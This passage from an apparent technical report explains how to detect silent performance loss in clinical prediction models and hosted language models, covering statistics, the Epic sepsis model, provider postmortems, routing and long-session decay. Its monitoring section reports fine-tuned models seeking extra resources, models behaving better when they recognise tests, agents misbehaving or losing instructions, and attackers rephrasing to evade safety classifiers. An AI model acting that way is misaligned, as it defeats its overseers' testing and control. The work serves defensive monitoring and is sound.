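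On two measures of shift, both outside hospitals differed from the reference by about 25 times the ordinary variation within it. But the model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. On a third measure, the Mahalanobis distance, the shift was about twice as large at the hospital where the AUC rose. Guan and Zhou tested 20 batches of images from each hospital, but only one model at two new sites, so their results show that a large shift can be harmless but not how often it is.

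Running more tests produces more false alarms. A team that tests 50 inputs every week at the 5% significance level should expect 2.5 false alarms a week when nothing has changed. Testing each input at the 0.1% level instead reduces this to about 2.6 a year.

Stricter significance levels do not reliably screen out changes that are real but trivial. With 100,000 patients in each sample and a typical spread of ages, a two-month difference in average age would be statistically significant. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which used 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after Covid-19 emerged, also found that detection depends heavily on sample size. The team should therefore decide in advance how large a change must be to matter, as well as how unlikely it must be to arise by chance.

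### Comparing new outputs with old ones

The same tests work on the model's predictions. A team can track the average predicted risk, the share of patients who trigger an alert, or the spread of the model's confidence. This takes far fewer tests than checking every input, and the tests will not flag input changes that don't affect the predictions.

Guan and Zhou proposed a confidence indicator of this type. At the hospital where the AUC fell, the predicted probabilities clustered around 50%, while at the other they separated more clearly. The indicator therefore distinguished the harmful shift from the harmless one, at least for these two hospitals. It assumes that a model's confidence falls when its performance does. The lactate model's confidence rose instead, so an indicator of this type would have missed its error.

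Output tests also miss errors that cancel out. If a model misses ten more sick patients a week and flags ten more healthy ones, the number of alerts stays the same. Even when the number changes, the model may still be working properly. If it used to alert on 170 of every 1,000 patients and now alerts on 240, the increase is far larger than chance would produce, but perhaps more patients are ill.

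Testing one output weekly at the 5% level gives two or three false alarms a year. A winter rise in infections can add another false alarm every year, unless the team compares each winter with earlier ones.

### Scoring each input separately

An *out-of-distribution score* measures how unfamiliar a single input is. Unlike tests on batches, it can help protect the next patient, because the system can immediately withhold a prediction or request a review. Garg and colleagues describe methods that use the model's confidence, the disagreement among several models, or the features the model extracts from the input.

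Each method can detect unfamiliar cases only if they look different on the measure it uses. A confidence-based check would have accepted the lactate reading of 18, while a simple range check would probably have rejected it. None of these methods can detect an input that looks familiar but has changed in meaning, as with the vaccinated Covid-19 patient.

False alarms are a problem because most inputs are ordinary. Suppose a detector passes 95% of ordinary inputs and flags 90% of unfamiliar ones, and that 1% of a hospital's 200 daily inputs are unfamiliar. It will flag about ten ordinary inputs and two unfamiliar ones each day. Only about 15% of the flags will be right, and staff may begin to ignore them.

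### Estimating accuracy without labels

A drift alarm does not measure how accurate the model still is. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that most research focuses on detecting shifts without assessing their effect on performance. Some methods try to estimate accuracy directly from unlabelled cases.

One of them, average thresholded confidence, comes from Garg and colleagues. It has three steps:

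1. Measure the model's accuracy on old labelled cases. Suppose it is 88%.
2. Find the confidence level that 88% of those cases exceed. Suppose it is 0.72.
3. Count how many new cases exceed 0.72. If 79% do, the estimated accuracy is 79%.

Garg and colleagues' method produced estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods in tests on image and language datasets. It assumes that the same threshold still separates the right proportion of cases after the shift, and they say it must fail for some kinds of shift.

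If the team is confident that it faces only covariate shift, it can reweight old results instead. Suppose a model was right for 95% of patients under 65 and 85% of older patients. If older patients go from 30% to 60% of admissions, the expected accuracy falls from 92% to 89%. This works only if the old data included enough patients from each group and the model's accuracy within each group has not changed.

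An accuracy estimate can cause false alarms through random variation or bias. Random variation matters most in small batches. If the true accuracy is 88% and the team raises an alarm whenever the estimate from 100 cases falls below 85%, about one batch in seven will trigger it by chance. Bias is worse, because a method that underestimates accuracy by five points after a harmless scanner change will do so in every batch. Collecting more unlabelled cases reduces the random variation but not the bias.

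### Why accuracy needs labels or assumptions

No cleverer method can remove this problem. Consider the model that now alerts on 240 of every 1,000 patients instead of 170, and suppose it simply alerts whenever one blood test is positive. Originally 100 of every 1,000 patients were ill, and the test was positive for 80 of them and for 90 healthy people. At least three explanations fit the rise:

| Situation | Alerts | Patients who are ill | Ill patients missed | Accuracy |
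|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 170 | 100 | 20 | 89% |
| Label shift: the disease has become twice as common | 240 | 200 | 40 | 88% |
| Covariate shift: more positive tests, each meaning the same as before | 240 | 131 | 18 | 85% |
| Concept drift: the test now gives more false positives | 240 | 100 | 20 | 82% |

The last three rows have identical inputs and identical outputs. Any method that uses only these must give the same estimate for all three, so it will be wrong for at least two of them.

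Garg and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the model, its accuracy on new data can be worked out only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together leave just one possible P(y|x). The covariate shift assumption, that P(y|x) has not changed, meets this condition if the new inputs lie within the range of the old ones. The label shift assumption, that P(x|y) has not changed, also meets it. But a method that is right under one assumption is wrong under the other, and the unlabelled data are not enough to determine which assumption holds.

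*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the related point that millions more unlabelled cases would describe the inputs more precisely but would not show how the labels had changed. Checking the diagnoses of even a few dozen patients with alerts would help distinguish the two cases in the table, because 67% of the alerts are correct under label shift and only 33% under concept drift.

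Knowledge from outside the data can also help. If the laboratory changed its blood test the week before the alerts increased, concept drift becomes the most likely explanation.

### How many labelled cases an audit needs

The position paper *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats shift detection and performance monitoring as separate stages with separate tests. Measuring performance directly usually requires labels, often more than people expect.

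Suppose a model had a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning that it caught 90% of patients with the disease, and a hospital wants to notice a fall to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, which statisticians call 80% power. If p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one, the number of confirmed positive cases it needs is approximately

n = (1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

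The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a two-sided 5% level and 80% power. Here the formula gives

n = (1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4)² / 0.1² ≈ 86

Only patients with the disease count towards the 86. If 1% of patients have it, the hospital must establish the true diagnosis of about 8,600 patients. At 200 predictions a day, the model takes 43 days to see that many patients, and it may be missing twice as many cases as before during that time.

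To detect a smaller drop, from 90% to 85%, the hospital needs many more positive cases, about 316 among 31,600 patients. The formula treats the old 90% as exact. If that figure also came from a sample, the hospital needs about 199 positive cases from each period to detect the larger drop.

Reviewers can save work by checking every patient with an alert and a random sample of those without, then weighting the sample to represent all patients without alerts. Checking only the patients with alerts would measure the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are correct, but not sensitivity, because the missed cases are all among patients without alerts.

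Few suppliers seem to plan for monitoring their models after deployment. According to *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, Dolin and colleagues found that only about 9% of the healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with plans for such surveillance.

### Testing as the labels arrive

Labels often arrive one at a time, so a team will want to check them before the full sample is in. But repeating an ordinary significance test raises the risk of a false alarm. A hospital that tests a separate sample each month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

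A *sequential test* sets its alarm limit with repeated checks in mind. One common type is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM. To look for a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the team keeps a running total and updates it whenever it confirms a positive case:

- If the model missed the case, add ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69.
- If the model caught it, subtract ln(0.9/0.8), or about 0.12.
- If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.

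The team raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, say 3. While sensitivity is 90%, the total tends to fall by about 0.04 per case, so it keeps returning to zero. If sensitivity drops to 80%, the total tends to rise by about the same amount. Starting from zero, five misses in a row would set off the alarm.

A CUSUM with a fixed limit will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes. Raising the limit makes false alarms less frequent but slows detection, so the team has to choose what false alarm rate to accept. The test also assumes that the labels are correct and come from a representative sample of patients. It still has to wait for those labels, which take 30 days in the readmission example.

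Overall performance figures can hide a decline in a small subgroup. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 50% for a tenth of patients, overall sensitivity drops only to 86%. *TRIAGE* recommends monitoring subgroups for this reason, but each subgroup needs its own 86 positive cases and adds false alarms.

Given these costs, it makes sense to run inexpensive checks on inputs and outputs continuously and use their alarms to decide when to collect extra labels. Labeling of a small random sample should continue even when there are no alarms, because it may be the only way to detect pure concept drift.

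### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known clinical example is a sepsis model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals. The model calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own health system. Its AUC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from its own studies at three sites.

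This does not show that the model got worse over time. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one of the Michigan researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. The model may never have worked well at Michigan by the definition that mattered to doctors there. In that case, a test for drift since installation would have found nothing, because the recent data would have resembled the reference data. Finding the problem would have required comparing the model's predictions with local diagnoses.

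In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on data from live operation, covering 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. All four had adjusted the model beforehand.

| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that are correct |
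|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version of Epic's model did better than the first at every site, but a threshold that suits one site may not suit another. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases, and nothing on the screen would show this. Wong and colleagues recommend that each health system test the model locally. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used the original version in August 2025.

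Measured performance also depends on what a team counts as a case. The figures in the table count each hospital stay once. When Wong and colleagues counted each prediction over the whole stay separately, Emory's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.76. A hospital that switched from the first method to the second would see a sudden drop in AUC even if the model had not changed.

Epic advises against relying on its sepsis model's scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that period, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude them, and the published AUC does not apply to those patients.

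### Models that age and models that hold up

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how models' error changes with age. They applied four standard types of model to 32 datasets on weather, airline delays, share prices and waiting times for hospital examinations. For each of the 128 combinations, they repeatedly trained a model on one year of data, tested it after a random delay, and divided the error on that test by the model's error just after training.

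Performance declined over time in 91% of the combinations. Some models got worse gradually, while others were accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. In a third group, the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors grew, which an average would not show.

The 91% figure is the share of combinations that showed some decline, not the share that failed dangerously. The datasets were also related, since 15 came from US airports and 11 from shares in one stock index. None of them involved diagnosis.

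Vela and colleagues deliberately chose data without abrupt changes, and they argue that drift in the data cannot fully explain the decline. But a model that nobody alters gives the same output for the same input, so its expected error can change only if the inputs or their relation to the outcome change. The study does show that changes too small to stand out on a chart can make one model fail but not another. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year while a simpler linear model stayed accurate.

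Some models also did not degrade when the data clearly drifted. Models of patient traffic and weather kept almost the same error for several years, despite a downward trend in the patient data and strong seasonal patterns in the weather data.

*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department model that its developers built on visits from 2006 to 2008 and tested on 93,733 visits in 2009 and 2010. During the test period, the H1N1 influenza pandemic occurred and the department changed its procedures, but the model still caught 76.4% of sepsis cases, close to its target of 80%.

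Retraining after an alarm can help when the shift is harmful. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* covers 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Its monitoring system, which used no labels, detected changes in demographics, admission sources and laboratory tests, and retraining in response to drift improved performance during the Covid-19 pandemic. But retraining after every alarm would have been unnecessary at Guan and Zhou's second hospital, and it can also make the model worse.

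### When a correct warning looks like an error

Even complete and prompt labels can mislead if people act on the predictions. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients would deteriorate without help, and that a model raises alerts for 170 patients, including 80 of those 100. Nurses treat everyone with an alert and prevent deterioration in half of the 80. Sixty patients then deteriorate, 40 with an alert and 20 without. The model's sensitivity appears to be 40/60, or 67%, when it is really 80%. The share of correct alerts appears to fall from 47% to 24%.

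If treatment prevented nine cases in ten, the model's apparent sensitivity would be only 29%. The model looks worse as it helps prevent more cases, so a hospital that trusted these figures might switch it off.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, ran simulations with a published model that uses health records. They left the model unchanged but made treatment after an alert more frequent and more effective, and the model's apparent AUC dropped significantly.

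A model can also appear more accurate than it is. In Wong and colleagues' study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and so contribute to the patient being labeled as having sepsis, which would make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy, although the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the hospitals introduced the new version.

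One remedy is to hide the predictions for a random group of patients and measure accuracy on them. This gives a fair comparison, but it may deny those patients a useful warning. Ansari and colleagues propose an estimate of what would have happened without the model:

sensitivity = 1 − M / (D + B)

M is the share of all patients who deteriorated without an alert, D is the total share who deteriorated, and B is the share whose deterioration the alerts prevented. In the example, this gives 1 − 0.02/(0.06 + 0.04) = 80%, the correct value.

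Nobody can observe how many cases the added treatment prevented (B), so Ansari and colleagues calculate this number from the treatment's effect and the increase in its use. This requires good data on everything that influences both who gets treated and who recovers, and no test can confirm that nothing is missing. The correction worked in simulations but has no results from a working hospital yet. It also allows only one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it does not fit a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

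## Checking language models and agents for unannounced change

Most organisations that use a large language model rely on a provider to run it. They send requests through a product such as a chat window or through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The model's behaviour can therefore change even when nothing changes on the customer's side.

The behavior of a language model or agent can change without notice for three reasons. The provider may alter the model or the hardware and software that run it, a router may send the request to a different model, or the session may grow long. Each cause needs its own check. For example, a log of model names can show that a different model was used, but not that a conversation has become too long.

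### GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. In one test, they asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. Half the numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

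GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters to four. The June version skipped the reasoning and called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, so it was bound to score about 50%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but made almost no difference in June.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first version, objected that changed behaviour is not the same as lost capability. A model has a capability if some prompt can bring it out, whereas its behaviour is what it does with the prompt it gets. Providers regularly fine-tune their models (train them a little further), which can change their behaviour without removing the capability.

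The first version of the study used only prime numbers, so a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 100%. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither version could tell primes from composites.

The drop persisted when Chen and colleagues added composite numbers to the test. This may be compatible with the critics' result, because the two sets of composites differed. The critics removed composites with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range where about 95% of composites have such a factor. A model that identifies even numbers and multiples of five as composite, and answers "prime" for most other numbers, would do well on the random set and badly on the critics' set. The March version may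 therefore have relied on simple checks like these that the June version did not use.

The distinction affects the repair, because a new prompt may restore a behaviour but not a missing capability. As the critics point out, it matters less to a customer whose product has stopped working. For example, the June version of GPT-4 tended to add extra text around the code it wrote, which a person can ignore but which may break a program that runs the code directly.

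GPT-4 did improve on questions that required combining several facts. Zou is quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* as saying that it is very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

### The same name, different behaviour

The two versions of GPT-4 had separate names, so a customer could stay with the March version until OpenAI withdrew it. Providers also offer aliases, which are names they can point to a newer version at any time.

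Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested "gpt-5-chat-latest". A second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. Graders counted harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as pushing back. In an earlier benchmark with the same prompts, in August 2025, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

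Results for an older model, GPT-4o, barely changed between the two dates, so a difference in the test procedure is a less likely explanation. The sample was small and the change was an improvement, but a customer who had tested the alias in August would have had outdated results by October.

GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT window as through the API, although OpenAI describes that API model as a way to test the chat product's behaviour. A team should therefore test through the interface its users use.

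### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

A provider can also degrade a model by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its Claude models. (A token, in the table, is a word or part of a word.)

| Fault | Began | Models | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
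| Misconfigured servers sometimes produced stray characters or broken code | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | By 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most likely next token | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4–12 September |

The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers sent more of them to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others because, after one request went to the wrong server, their next was likely to go there too.

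Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed the first fix for the routing fault 30 days after the fault began. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its public status page that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed the faults. It relied too much on noisy evaluations, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so an answer affected by a fault could still pass. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which users had seen problems. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and the compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations.

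A workaround that engineers added for a related problem in December 2024 had been hiding the compiler bug. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. Similarly, the autopilot on China Airlines 006 concealed the growing load by correcting for it.

A small share of bad requests is hard to find in an average. Suppose that a healthy server answers 90% of test questions correctly and a wrong server only 70% (these two figures are illustrative). The overall score then depends on the share of requests that go astray:

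| What the team measures | Score | Answers needed to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% misrouted | 89.84% | About 277,000 |
| All traffic, 16% misrouted | 86.8% | About 740 |
| The wrong servers alone | 70% | About 24 |

The last column uses the earlier formula for auditing a clinical model, with the same false-alarm and detection rates. Scoring each group of servers separately makes the fault thousands of times easier to find. Only the provider can do this, since customers usually cannot see which server answered. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

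### Changes in the product around the model

In spring 2026 the model and the API stayed the same, but Claude Code got worse for some users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
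- On 26 March it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The deletion was supposed to happen once, but a bug repeated it on every later turn. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, including a limit of 25 words between actions. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Only some of this was unannounced. Anthropic explained the lower reasoning effort in a message inside the product and later made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the new default.

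The other two changes passed the company's checks. The deletion bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in stale sessions, and an unrelated experiment suppressed it in most of the sessions Anthropic's staff ran. Finding the cause took over a week. The length instruction passed several weeks of testing, but a wider set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic does not say what share of requests any of the three changes affected.

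Both post-mortems are the company's own account, and other providers may have had similar faults without publishing them. Reliable counts of silent failures are hard to find. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports that existing monitoring missed 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents, but this percentage is a poor guide to how often language models degrade silently. The paper treats the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system as an AI failure, and its full set of 50 incidents includes synthetic composites, although the abstract calls them real-world incidents.

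### When another model answers

A *router* chooses which model answers a request. Providers use routers for safety as well as cost. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's chat product moves particularly sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They add that outsiders cannot test this at scale.

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a router that can switch users from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Automated classifiers check for signs of suspicious activity and reroute high-risk requests. Telling attackers from defenders is difficult because both often ask for the same thing, such as a search for weaknesses in a program. Users who need the stronger model for legitimate work can verify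 their identity to regain access.

OpenAI expected the router to affect a very small share of requests, but accepted that it would sometimes reroute legitimate work. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) counts dozens of complaints about this in the product's public issue tracker, and says that repeated flags can cause every request from an account to be rerouted.

The API's request logs show which model answered. OpenAI first added an on-screen notice to a test version of the command-line program and planned to add it to the other versions within days. Until then, some users could have received answers from GPT-5.2 without seeing a notice.

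The best reason to tell users about a switch to a weaker model is that its answers will still be plausible. Suppose a developer asks for a security review of a payment system and the router sends the request to GPT-5.2. If the review misses a flaw that GPT-5.3-Codex would have found, the developer will see only a clean report. A developer who knows about the switch can ask for access to the stronger model, use another tool or have a colleague check the code.

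There are also reasons not to notify users. An attacker who sees a notice learns which wording triggered the classifier and can rephrase until no notice appears. In a conversation about suicide, telling users that the system has classed them as high-risk could discourage them from continuing.

The case for telling users that they have been switched to a weaker model seems stronger in cybersecurity. Attackers can often recognise a weaker model from its answers, so secrecy delays them only a little, while honest users have no reason to suspect a switch. Telling users which model answered, but not what triggered the switch, gives them most of what they need.

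The provider could also refuse the request openly by returning an error, which interrupts the work but which nobody can mistake for a good answer. According to a passage quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, the API does this if OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn a customer's access to the model.

### How long conversations reduce accuracy

A language model has no separate memory of a conversation. With each new message, the software normally sends the earlier messages again, including the model's own replies. If one reply was wrong, the model may build on the error in its next reply.

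*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) measured this in two experiments. One used 48 arithmetic problems, each revealed piece by piece over four to nine turns. Each model received the same information either with or without its own earlier replies. Keeping the replies reduced GPT-4o-mini's success on the final answer from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's success also fell, from 96% to 85%, but that difference could have been due to chance.

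The other experiment used 100-turn conversations in which a model had to track something that changed, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. A separate program calculated the right answer at every turn. Three models each went through 30 conversations. With the full conversation history, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in conversations where the questions never got harder.

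Şenol then replaced the history with a short, correct summary of the current state, such as the stock in each warehouse. With this summary, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 65% and 71%.

The collapse gave little outward sign. Şenol tracked several measures that do not need the right answer, and for GPT-4o-mini they moved as follows:

| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% | 8% |
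| Similarity of repeated replies | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Absence of contradictions between reasoning steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The replies became more alike as they became less accurate. The reasoning became only slightly less coherent, and in a replay of the shorter experiment coherence rose for GPT-4o-mini. A model with the wrong stock figure can reason from it consistently, so similarity and coherence stay high. The Royal Majesty's position alarm failed for a similar reason, because it compared two estimates that shared the same error.

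Şenol also applied standard drift detectors to these measures, with alarm limits set to keep false alarms rare. None gave a reliable early warning across the models, partly because one conversation contains little data. Şenol calculates the smallest fall in accuracy that a detector can reliably find, using essentially the same formula that the clinical audit used to find the number of cases. If accuracy starts at 80% and the detector uses the last 20 answers, that fall is about 24 percentage points. Pooling the same 20 turns from six conversations reduces it to 10 points, and from 18 conversations to 5. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the detector runs only once and that the answers are independent.

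The models in these experiments were not the strongest available, and even the hardest questions were too easy to test one stronger model. The 20-turn limit should not be applied to other models or to ordinary conversation. The summaries were written by a program that was always right, and summaries that a model writes for itself would probably help less. Even so, where a task has a definite state, such as a list of permissions or an account balance, software should store that state outside the conversation and send the current version with each request.

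### Safeguards and instructions in long sessions

Safety behaviour can also change during a conversation. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests of the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often overall. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation continued. GPT-4o therefore gave a simulated user who became steadily more delusional the least help when it was most needed. A test that stopped after five turns, or averaged all 20, would have missed this difference.

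Change can also extend over weeks. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed four weeks of repeated conversations with GPT-4.1 and found that it asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. The mix of users' emotional states did not noticeably change, so it does not explain the decline. When the distress was internal, the model also set limits, pushed back or referred users elsewhere more often, so it is unclear whether the users were less safe.

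An agent can lose context it needs to act safely. In one well-documented case, a bug in Claude Code deleted the model's reasoning, though not the user's instructions. The agent kept editing files and running commands with less and less record of why it had chosen to. Users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

An agent can also lose instructions when it shortens its history to make room. Suppose a user begins with "Ask me before you delete anything." Two hours later, the agent replaces the early messages with a summary that lists the files it has changed but leaves out this request. The agent would still have permission to delete files but would no longer have the instruction to ask first. A safer design enforces the rule in the software that carries out the deletion, so it holds whatever the summary contains.

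### A monitoring procedure

Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend testing prompts continuously rather than only at release, because a provider can update a model at any time. Like any periodic audit, a nightly test detects changes late, by half a day on average plus the time it takes someone to read the result.

The team should first pin the version by requesting a dated model instead of an alias. This prevents the kind of change Kirgis and colleagues found, but the provider's servers and the product around the model can still change. In 2025, faults at Anthropic affected models whose names stayed the same. Pinning is also temporary. Providers retire old versions, and the team needs time to test the replacement before that happens.

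Next, it needs a fixed set of test cases from its own work, with clear scoring rules. The tests should use the same interface, settings and system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) as real users do. They should also run in many separate sessions. If users sent to a faulty server tend to be sent there again, as in August 2025, a test that runs in a single session will probably miss the fault.

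Quality tests alone are insufficient because safety behaviour can change separately. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, demonstrated this by fine-tuning two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The models became more willing to comply with harmful requests and seek extra resources for themselves. In a preliminary run, the average over seven kinds of safety test did not change, because the change was concentrated in a few of them. Refusals and permissions should therefore have their own scores.

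One of Kaplan's models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, it gave nearly normal answers until 90% of its training examples were harmful, but with reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. Kaplan concludes that safety tests should cover both settings. This matters for products like Claude Code, where the provider may reduce the default reasoning effort, although Kaplan did not test levels between reasoning and no reasoning.

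Permission tests for an agent should check its actions. A tester can give the agent a disposable folder containing one file that it must not delete, assign it a task that would be easier without that file, then check whether the file is still there. Asking the agent whether it would delete the file gives weaker evidence. Kaplan describes earlier work in which a model gave acceptable answers in chat tests but misbehaved when working as an agent. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it, so the team should include some cases that closely resemble ordinary work.

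Some tests must last as long as real sessions. If one session in twenty runs past 60 turns, the team should run the same refusal and permission tests at turns 1, 20 and 60. It should also leave one session idle for over an hour and run another long enough for the agent to summarise its history. A short, uninterrupted test would not have revealed Claude Code's deletion bug.

Each answer should have a log entry that records the model that produced it, the product and system prompt versions, the reasoning setting and the turn number. When quality falls, the team can compare answers from before and after each change. The log depends on what the provider reports, so it will show rerouting to GPT-5.2 but not a faulty server.

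| Change | Would pinning prevent it? | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| New version behind an alias | Yes | Nightly test set |
| Faulty servers | No | Nightly tests in many sessions |
| Rerouting to a weaker model | No | Log of which model answered |
| New system prompt in a product | No | Nightly tests through the product |
| Reasoning deleted after an idle hour | No | Test with a long pause |
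| Accuracy lost as the history grows | No | Test at realistic length |

### Telling a real fall from noise

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so its score can vary even if nothing has changed. Suppose a model got 360 of a team's 400 test questions right (90%) in the baseline run and 344 (86%) last night.

If the two runs had used different questions, a gap of at least four points in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. That is weak evidence. But both runs used the same questions, so the team can compare them one by one:

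| | Right last night | Wrong last night |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the baseline run | 334 | 26 |
| Wrong in the baseline run | 10 | 30 |

The 364 questions with the same result both times show no change in either direction. Of the other 36, the model lost 26 and gained 10. If the model had not changed, losses and gains would be equally likely, like heads and tails. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test:

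z = (26 − 10) / √(26 + 10) = 16/6 ≈ 2.7

A split at least this uneven occurs by chance only about 1% of the time, so the fall is probably real. It is likely between about one and seven percentage points.

The team should confirm an alarm before acting on it. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a nightly test will give three or four false alarms a year. Rerunning the test rules out most of them, but if the baseline was a lucky run, every later run will look worse. The team should also rerun the old version if it is still available. Kaplan recommends a similar *null test*, which compares two runs of the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance.

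The calculation also assumes the questions are independent. If the 400 consist of 100 questions in four wordings each, the model will tend to gain or lose all four together, and the result will look more certain than it is. Kaplan avoids this by counting each question once, however many wordings it has.

A result of "no change" should also be reported with the size of change the test could reliably detect. If about 30 answers normally differ between runs, a 400-question test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about four percentage points, but it will often miss a smaller one. If the 3% drop from Anthropic's length limit means three percentage points, the team would need about 650 questions for the same chance of detecting it. Permission tests are usually fewer, so their results are less certain. An agent that passes all 50 tests in a set could still break the rules in up to about 6%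 of similar cases.

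## Telling the operator what has been lost

When a check finds a loss, the system still has to alert the operator in a way that changes what they do. A useful alert conveys which protection is gone, what still works, what the operator must do now, and how soon. The words "fault" and "degraded" omit nearly all of this, as did the "PROT LOST" message on Air France 447, which did not specify that the aircraft could now stall.

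The messages below are invented examples for three losses discussed earlier.

| Loss | Uninformative message | Useful message |
|---|---|---|
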